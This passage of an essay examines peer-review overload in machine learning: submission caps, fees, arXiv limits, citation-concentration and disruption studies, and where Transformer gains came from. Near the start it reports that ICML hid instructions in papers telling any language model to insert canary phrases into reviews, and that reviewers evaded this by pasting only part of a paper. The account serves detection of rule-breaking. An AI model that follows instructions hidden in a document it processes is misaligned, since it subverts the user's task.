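This shows that the choice of rule hardly mattered, which is weaker than showing that language models don't affect judgement. In a later survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using one anyway. The detector Pangram rated 48% of the reviews from people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% from people under the looser rule. If those ratings are roughly right, the choice of rule affected language-model use in about one review in eight. Even if using a language model shifted a review's score by half a point, the average would move by only 0.06, too little for the study to detect.

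ICML also hid instructions in the papers under the ban that told any language model given the file to insert two phrases into the review, drawn at random from a list of about 170,000. The chairs caught 398 reviewers who were also authors at the conference and desk-rejected 497 of their papers. The method flagged only 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, far fewer than the survey suggests, because reviewers could evade it by pasting in only part of the paper.

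Dudík and colleagues cite evidence that software could improve reviewing. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 covering over 20,000 reviews, 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. Judges who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. In another experiment, researchers planted an error in a paper, and only one of 79 human reviews mentioned it. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could find some of the planted errors.

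### Twenty papers, or one for newcomers

Each additional submission has some value to its author, so a conference can try to limit submissions, and several venues now do. They applied their limits to everyone at once, so unlike the NeurIPS and ICML chairs, they have no comparison group. The field is also growing so quickly that a before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret.

For its 2027 conference, ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions. Each author may also appear on only one submission that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer must have had a paper accepted at one of the listed conferences or journals. ICLR said it would flag submissions over either limit while authors were still submitting abstracts, and would reject any excess at random if it remained at the full-paper deadline. Random rejection can hurt coauthors who submitted only one paper. If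 a professor is on 25 submissions and withdraws none, a student on one of them has a 20% chance of losing it to the random rejection.

The chairs write that 20 papers is an unreasonable number for one person, and that they could have defended a much lower cap. They set it high because junior members of large groups often cannot control which papers their supervisor joins. Since fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded 20 the year before, the cap cannot have reduced submissions much.

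The cap on papers per author also limits gift authorship. A group of newcomers can escape the one-paper rule by adding a qualified colleague who did none of the work. ICLR's chairs admit that their rule encourages people to sell or give away such authorships, and they ask anyone who hears of an arrangement to report it. Under the cap, one colleague can be added to at most 20 papers.

The previous year's figures allow a rough estimate of the newcomer rule's effect. About 3,900 papers at ICLR 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 1,560 of these (40%) had an author who submitted more than one such paper. If these papers came in pairs, the rule would have removed 780 of them, 4% of all submissions, and avoided about 3,100 reviews. At the acceptance rate for papers without a qualified author, about 90 of the 780 would have been accepted. The number of accepted papers lost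 would probably have been smaller, since authors who had to choose would tend to submit their better paper.

The main objection to the rule concerns those 90 or so papers. The rule makes a newcomer with two good papers hold one back but lets an established researcher submit 20 weak ones. The chairs say it also disadvantages established scientists from other fields who have published widely but never at a listed venue.

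ICLR also requires authors to review. Anyone on three or more papers must review at least six, and each paper with a qualified author must have one who is registered to review at least three. The minimum of six does not rise with further papers, so the people who burden the system most have to do the least reviewing per submission. An author on three papers must do two reviews for each, and an author on 20 must do about a third of a review for each.

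ICLR's decisions are due this month, and the chairs have promised to share data on how the limits worked. Outsiders can also check how they worked, because ICLR publishes its reviews.

### ICML's rule against thin slicing

ICML has made rules about the content of papers as well as their number. A 2026 rule requires reviewers to treat everything an author submits to the conference as prior work. If two of the author's papers are on related topics, each must cite and discuss the other, and the author must attach an anonymous copy of the other paper to each. Agarwal and colleagues introduced the rule because they saw many submissions that did little to advance the field, and thought generative AI was making the problem worse.

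If the invented student submitted one paper testing her module on CIFAR-100 and another testing it on a similar dataset, her reviewers would now see both and could ask what the second one adds. A group with three substantial papers on one theme could still submit all of them, whereas a cap limits substantial papers and slices alike.

The rule is hard to enforce because reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, so they depend on the author to declare a closely related submission. An author who doesn't declare it may escape notice if different people review the two papers. The penalty is therefore severe. The chairs may reject every paper by any author of an offending submission, whether or not that author knew about the breach. A supervisor with ten submissions could have all ten rejected because of one student's breach. This gives supervisors a strong reason to read what goes out under their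 names, but it also punishes the other students on those papers, who did nothing wrong.

No count of rejections for thin slicing appears to be public. The 497 rejections mentioned above were for breaking the rules on reviewing.

### TMLR's sliding quota

A flat cap on submissions per author counts a paper the same whether it has one author or ten. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) proposes that a paper count less toward each author's cap when more people share the work. Shah's own journal, TMLR, has adopted a version of the idea.

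Each author starts the year with a budget of 2. A paper with *a* authors costs each of them 1/H, where

H = 1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/aᵖ.

The editors choose *p* by deciding how many papers a member of a large team may submit. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* allows nine papers a year to someone who writes only nine-author papers. With an annual budget of 2, each of those papers must count as 2/9. A paper counts as 1/H, so H must equal 4.5 when *a* is 9, which makes *p* about 0.54. For a sole author, H = 1, so each paper counts as 1 and the limit is two a year.

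The last column of the table shows how much credit a researcher would collect as first author of all these papers. It uses Shah's method of dividing each paper's credit in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down the list of authors, a pattern that fits surveys of how researchers assign credit.

| Authors per paper | Cost to each author | Papers allowed per year | First author's total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
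| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 3.2 |

A sole author who adds eight idle names to every paper can raise the total credit from 2.0 to 3.2. Shah showed that such padding cannot raise a first author's credit above 2.0 when *p* is 1, but that setting would limit someone on nine-author papers to five submissions a year. TMLR's figures let people on large teams submit more papers, but they are easier to exploit by adding names.

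Padding the author list, however, uses up some of each added author's submission budget. Nine people can submit 18 papers a year between them if each writes alone, but only nine if they all sign every paper. Padding works best with co-authors who would never have used their own budgets. It also helps anyone whose employer counts papers, since each of the nine would then list nine papers instead of two.

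Reviewers and action editors, who run the review of individual papers, get a double budget as a reward for helping. Desk-rejected papers also use up budget, so a careless submission counts even if no reviewer sees it. But every author must have enough budget left, so a student whose supervisor has used up the year's budget cannot submit their joint paper. Shah makes this criticism of flat caps, and it applies to the sliding version too. Like any cap, the quota also does little about people who submit one weak paper each, so the editors still have to desk-reject those.

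### arXiv's monthly limit

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at any time. Boboris calls the limits a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The record number of submissions in September led to almost 9,000 support tickets for the staff and volunteer moderators.

The rule covers all subjects together and counts rejected submissions, but not papers that a co-author submits, according to a summary for mathematicians by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon. Researchers therefore do not have to leave colleagues off papers to stay within the limit, and a supervisor's submissions do not use up a student's allowance. However, members of a group can take turns submitting, so ten colleagues can submit 20 papers a month between them. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large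 collaborations to do this.

Submissions to arXiv have kept growing despite the limit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, another record and 4.4% more than in September. October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month of data is not enough to tell whether the limit slowed the rise. The high total is not surprising, because the limit does not affect someone who posts one or two papers a month.

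Avasthi objects to the reasoning behind the limit. A researcher whose AI agents run analyses overnight may get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi considers this human science because people still choose the questions. In Avasthi's view, the limit ties the amount of science that enters the record to the hours that volunteer moderators can spare. This describes arXiv's decision accurately, and Boboris gives much the same reason for it. Avasthi and Boboris disagree about whether a repository should keep human checks at their current level when moderators cannot keep up.

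### Paying to submit

In 2026, the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI introduced a fee of $100 per submission, which made each additional paper cost money without forbidding it. The conference waived the fee for papers whose authors appeared on no other submission and set the income aside to support reviewing.

The exemption treats newcomers differently from ICLR's rule. Someone with a single paper pays nothing, and someone with two can submit both for $200. An author on 20 papers would pay $2,000, which a large company could easily pay but a student without a grant could not. The fee is several times the cost of producing a paper with an early AI system, about $15, so it could deter people who submit machine-made manuscripts in bulk, but it is tiny compared with the months of salary behind a careful paper. Co-authors can also split the fee, so five would pay $20 each.

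One year with a fee cannot show how many papers it deterred, because the number of papers was rising anyway. TMLR charges nothing, while *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* proposes that authors bid for reviews, so that the price would rise with demand. Bidding would favour rich groups even more than a fixed fee, unless the organisers gave everyone the same bidding budget.

### Rationing papers or judging them

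All these caps are flawed because they limit the number of papers without assessing their quality. Their defenders reply that authors will hold back their weaker papers, which depends on whether authors can rank their own work. In a survey that accompanied the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed about a third of the time. When one of an author's papers was accepted and another rejected, the author had ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time, which is respectable given how noisy the decisions were. Lawford's evidence from ICML also favoured authors' rankings, and the conference now uses them to alert area chairs when authors and reviewers disagree sharply about a paper.

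Editors can also desk-reject papers they judge to be poor, without sending them to reviewers. Reiter reports that the computational-linguistics journal TACL desk-rejects two-thirds of submissions in some months. Reiter has had papers unfairly desk-rejected, including at TACL, and used to think authors deserved feedback after months of work. But some submissions now come from language models or from people who mainly want a longer CV, and Reiter no longer thinks editors owe those authors a review.

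arXiv has a quality rule of its own, a one-year ban for submitting unchecked AI output. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". References to papers that don't exist would qualify, and so would a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Research-integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) approved of the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. It also catches only carelessness. A dull 80-line change with real references and a tidy table would pass.

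Concern for their reputation may also restrain some authors. ICLR reveals every submission's authors after review, even if the paper was rejected or withdrawn, so anyone can see who submitted ten poor papers. In a survey of over 2,000 machine-learning researchers that Dudík and colleagues cite, respondents thought that open reviews could help deter AI-generated submissions, but nobody has measured the effect.

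The public-administration journal JPART combines a submission cap with a judgement of quality. Since July 2026, it has allowed each author, regardless of seniority, three manuscripts a year. If the editors reject the first two without sending them to reviewers, the author cannot submit a third until January.

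## Whether small papers add up to progress

Editors who cap submissions expect the extra papers to add little, while many people who fund and assess science assume that more papers bring more progress. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, compare the second view to a pile of sand. Each paper is a grain, and most grains change nothing, but any new one could start an avalanche that reshapes the pile. They argue that when sand falls too fast, many small slides interfere with one another and no single grain can move the whole pile.

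They also doubt that more papers are better, because readers who face too many judge each one by how it relates to a few famous papers. Authors learn to present their work that way, and ideas that are hard to relate to those papers get less attention.

### Attention in large fields

Chu and Evans tested this on 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, with 1.8 billion citations. They took the papers from Web of Science, a commercial database that sorts research into 241 subjects, and measured a subject's size by the number of papers published in it each year. The table shows how citations in electrical and electronic engineering shifted as the subject grew.

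| Papers published in the year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the least-cited half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

Famous papers also became harder to displace. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each subject's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's ranking. The correlation was about 0.25 in subjects with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those with 100,000. In the largest subjects, the top 1% of papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just below them received about 17% fewer.

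The concentration of attention has been measured, at least up to 2014, but any harm from it is inferred, because citation counts cannot identify papers that would have mattered if more people had read them. Researchers may also cite the same papers because they use the same good tools. The most-cited paper in molecular biology every year since 1982 describes a 1976 method for measuring protein, yet Chu and Evans accept that nobody would call the field stagnant. Machine-learning papers cite Adam for a similar reason.

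The cause is also uncertain. In the *Supplementary Information* to their article, Chu and Evans consider whether young fields explore until they settle on a fruitful set of ideas, which then attracts more researchers. In that case, a field's age would explain both its growth and the concentration. They found that size mattered even after accounting for time, but they could not rule out other causes.

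Machine learning may be an exception. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post on the article, calls the article's thesis very plausible but suggests that tools a small laboratory can easily test may still spread fast, and gives deep learning as an example. Machine learning did replace its standard neural network for language within a few years of 2017, while paper submissions were rising rapidly.

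Chu and Evans do not recommend limiting how many papers each author publishes. They warn that, without other changes, authors may respond by dropping their riskier ideas. They would rather see leading journals reserve space for unfamiliar work and employers reward fewer, deeper papers.

### The dispute over disruption

Chu and Evans also reported that papers in large fields are less likely to "disrupt" earlier work. By their estimate, 8.8% of papers are highly disruptive in a field that publishes 1,000 a year, and 0.6% in a field that publishes 100,000. The larger field would still produce more disruptive papers each year, 600 compared with 88, but that is only about seven times as many from a hundred times as many papers.

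The meaning of these numbers depends on how researchers measure disruption. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) used the CD index in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. The index covers all work from the five years after a paper's publication that cites the paper or any of its references. Each later work scores 1 if it cites the paper but none of its references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these scores. If three later works cite only the paper, one cites both and one cites only the references, the index is (3 − 1 + 0)/5 = 0.4.

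The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because people who cited it stopped citing the models it replaced. A 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham, which applied an existing theorem to calculate how electrons behave, scores −0.22. The work in both papers won Nobel prizes, so a low score does not mean a paper is unimportant.

Across 25 million papers, Park and colleagues found that the average disruptiveness score fell between 1945 and 2010 from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed, and the average fell because the number of less disruptive papers grew.

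In August 2026 *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues. A paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because the database lists no references that later papers could also cite. The Economist reports that the critics randomly sampled 100 papers with this score and found that 93 did have references, which the database had missed. Such gaps are more common in older records. Suppose papers from 1950 and 2010 have the same true average score of 0.02, but the database lacks the references of 20% of the older papers and 2% of the newer ones. The measured averages would be 0.216 and 0.040, an apparent fall of more than 80%.

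According to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, almost all of the decline disappears after the correction. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, adds that this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the critics used a worse database, which has about three times as many entries without references and includes 456 *For Dummies* guides. Web of Science included 48 of the critics' 100 sampled papers and had references for 45 of those. When Park and colleagues applied the critics' statistical model to their own original data, average disruptiveness still fell by 0.082, which they say is about the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

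A fall of 0.082 is also only about a fifth as large as the falls in the raw averages. Missing references may not explain the whole difference, because the model also adjusts for changes in how authors cite. But even by Park and colleagues' figures, most of the drop in the 2023 graphs did not reflect a loss of disruptiveness.

Longer reference lists can also lower the index, an objection that *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) makes. For example, suppose each work that cites a paper has a 2% chance of also citing any given one of the paper's references. If the paper has 11 references, 20% of the works that cite it will also cite at least one of them. If it has 55, 67% will. The average score, counting only works that cite the paper, drops from 0.60 to −0.34 even though the paper's ideas are the same. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not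 measure scientific innovation*, reject the index altogether.

This dispute offers critics of machine-learning papers little support. The 2023 study covers papers only up to 2010, and Park and colleagues cite several studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields such as AI. The doubts also apply to Chu and Evans's disruption results, which use a closely related index, but not to their figures on citation shares and rankings.

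### What it costs to read the literature

The evidence on readers' time comes more directly from machine learning. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, analysed the titles and abstracts of 24,772 NeurIPS papers from 1987 to 2024. The abstracts' average Flesch reading-ease score fell from about 24 to about 13. Adding a syllable to every eighth word would lower the score by about that much. Scores for arXiv abstracts in other sciences declined more slowly.

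Acronyms in NeurIPS titles rose about tenfold, from 0.33 to 3.21 per 100 words. If titles have nine words and at most one acronym each, the share containing an acronym rose from one in 34 to more than one in four. About 89% of the acronyms in NeurIPS abstracts appeared fewer than ten times, compared with 79% across science. Rangarajan and Krishnan infer that readers keep learning abbreviations they will never need again. The comparison with all of science exaggerates the problem, though, because an acronym has far fewer chances to recur in 25,000 NeurIPS abstracts than in the 18 million from across science.

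Reference lists grew from about 11 entries per paper in 1987 to 61 in 2022, then shrank to 55 in 2024. The conference's output grew about fiftyfold from 1987 to 2024, so a typical paper now cites a much smaller share of the literature, even though it has five times as many references.

Rangarajan and Krishnan counted syllables, acronyms and references, which are signs of how much effort reading takes, but they didn't time anyone reading. Spending five minutes on each of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would take about 440 hours, or eleven working weeks.

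Their other checks give mixed results. Six language models rated the same abstracts as about equally readable until 2022 and clearer since. Rangarajan and Krishnan suspect that the models rate AI-assisted text highly because it is fluent on the surface. The formulas could also be at fault, since Cunningham and colleagues mention research in which scores from statistical language models predicted difficulty better than a Flesch formula did. A test with human readers could show which measure is more accurate.

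The most-cited tenth of NeurIPS papers had abstracts that were slightly easier to read than those of the least-cited tenth, with readability scores of 20.8 and 18.7. This fits the idea that hard-to-read papers attract fewer readers, but the gap is small, and it may instead exist because experienced groups produce both better papers and better prose.

Researchers who can't read everything rely on surveys, papers that summarise other papers, and AI now makes these easy to produce in bulk. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) compare the flood of surveys to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by overloading it with requests. They collected 10,063 computer-science papers posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 whose titles contained words such as "survey" or "review". The number posted each year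 rose throughout the period, with growth speeding up around 2022 and 2023, and a detector gave later papers higher scores for AI-written text. More than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, appeared within about a month.

The title search is crude, since it would also catch a paper about product reviews. Lin and colleagues also compared ten recent surveys of one topic and found that pairs shared 60–70% of their references on average. They treat this overlap as a possible sign of a common AI source, but they had no older, human-written surveys for comparison, and good surveys of one topic should cite many of the same papers.

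Lin and colleagues argue that the flood of surveys hides sound ones, confuses newcomers and may lead weak surveys to cite one another until they look important. These harms are plausible, but the researchers did not measure them. They propose replacing many one-off surveys with a few "live" ones that a community keeps up to date.

### The case for many small trials

Defenders of small papers can accept that the literature is tiring to read and still think the volume is worthwhile. Nobody knows in advance which changes will work, so a field can find good ones by trying many. Suppose one small change in a thousand deserves to become standard, and each paper tests one change. The chance of finding at least one such change is about 10% with 100 papers and about 99% with 5,000. The other papers do little damage if readers ignore them.

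The extra good results help only if readers can tell them from the false ones, as with the careless lab in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. If one in five of the useless changes also appears to work, because of lucky seeds or weak baselines, readers will see about 1,000 false ideas alongside the five good ones. Peer review is too noisy to separate them, so the search is useful only if somebody carefully repeats the promising trials.

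Small papers have sometimes added up to progress, as the history of the Transformer shows. Current language models still follow the basic plan of the 2017 design, but most of them use modestly changed versions of several parts, which other researchers developed.

A network has to rescale its internal numbers, or they may grow or shrink until training fails. The original Transformer subtracted the numbers' average and divided by their standard deviation, so 3 and 4 became −1 and 1. In 2019 Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich proposed skipping the subtraction and dividing by the root mean square, which turns 3 and 4 into 0.85 and 1.13 with less arithmetic. Most designs now also rescale before each layer instead of after it.

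The Transformer reads all the words of a text at once, so it needs a way to mark their order. The 2017 version added a fixed pattern of waves to the numbers for each word. Rotary encoding, which spread from 2021, rotates those numbers by an angle that grows with the word's position. If each position adds 10 degrees, the fifth and eighth words differ by 30 degrees, and so do the 105th and 108th. This makes it easy for the network to compare words by how far apart they are.

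SwiGLU, the small change that held up in re-tests, dates from 2020. Many developers also switched the schedule for lowering the learning rate, which scales the size of each training update, from an inverse square root to a cosine curve. Each change takes a few lines of code.

### How the gains divide

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much computing such changes save. It compared a small modern Transformer with a version that had the four changes reversed, and with an LSTM, the main design for language models before 2017. In its measure, a method that reaches the same score with half the arithmetic has a gain of 2×.

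Most single changes gained less than 2×, and the choice of schedule made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together gave only 7.9×, while multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, predicts 21.7×. Even if every paper reported its gain accurately, multiplying the figures would give a total nearly three times too high.

The switch to the Transformer behaved differently, because its advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and fitted a curve to the results of each design:

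loss − 1.9 = A / C^α,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no network can avoid. They found A = 86.2 and α = 0.093 for the Transformer, and A = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM. By these curves, a Transformer can match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ operations by using about a seventh of the computing. At 10²² operations it needs only about 1/340. Reversing the four later changes lowered α only slightly, to 0.089, so Gundlach and colleagues treat their benefit as constant.

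They then extended the curves to the computing budgets of 2023. Because gains multiply, the shares in the table use logarithms.

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and training text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the smaller changes together | 2.6× | 12% |

The total is about 3,360×. An earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on hundreds of published language models, was 22,000× for 2012 to 2023. Another researcher has argued that such estimates may be about ten times too high.

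The middle row of the table comes from a correction to an earlier paper. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times more computing power to make the network about 5.4 times larger and the training text only 1.9 times longer. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small networks in the 2020 experiments. The estimate of 3.7× assumes that developers had followed the earlier advice, and nobody knows how many did. Still, it suggests that a careful re-test can be worth more than years of small modifications.

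These results are evidence against the idea that progress in language models is mostly a sum of small steps, but the numbers are uncertain. The largest network had 29 million weights, and the extrapolation covers budgets many thousands of times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two values of α by 25% either way, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, though the two big changes still accounted for most of it. They also acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the LSTM, since researchers have spent far less effort on training LSTMs at large scale.

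Crediting the Transformer also hides earlier steps. It combined attention, which other researchers had introduced for translation in 2014, with layer normalisation from 2016, a variant of an existing technique. Tracing the 352× back through these papers would reveal more authors and some modest changes. The accounting also counts only savings in arithmetic. It omits, for example, the more stable training that the newer way of rescaling provides and the time that other small inventions save on the same hardware. It stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning produced large gains in reasoning.

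If a few changes bring most of the gain, a field has good reason to make many attempts, as long as they differ from one another. The invented student and 5,000 others who each alter 80 lines of the same classifier will search thoroughly around that design but are unlikely to find its replacement. Qiu thinks shared code and benchmarks encourage this kind of search in image processing, because students who start from an existing program look for new ideas only within the task the benchmark defines. For example, many researchers train networks to sharpen photographs that a computer has shrunk, although real cameras lose detail in other ways. A higher score then shows progress on the benchmark, and perhaps in the method, but not necessarily in sharpening real photographs. Qiu blames the rewards for quick, comparable results, not the students.

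Small experiments may also miss the most valuable ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a change could make small networks worse and large ones better. A student with one computer would see only the lower score and probably drop the idea.
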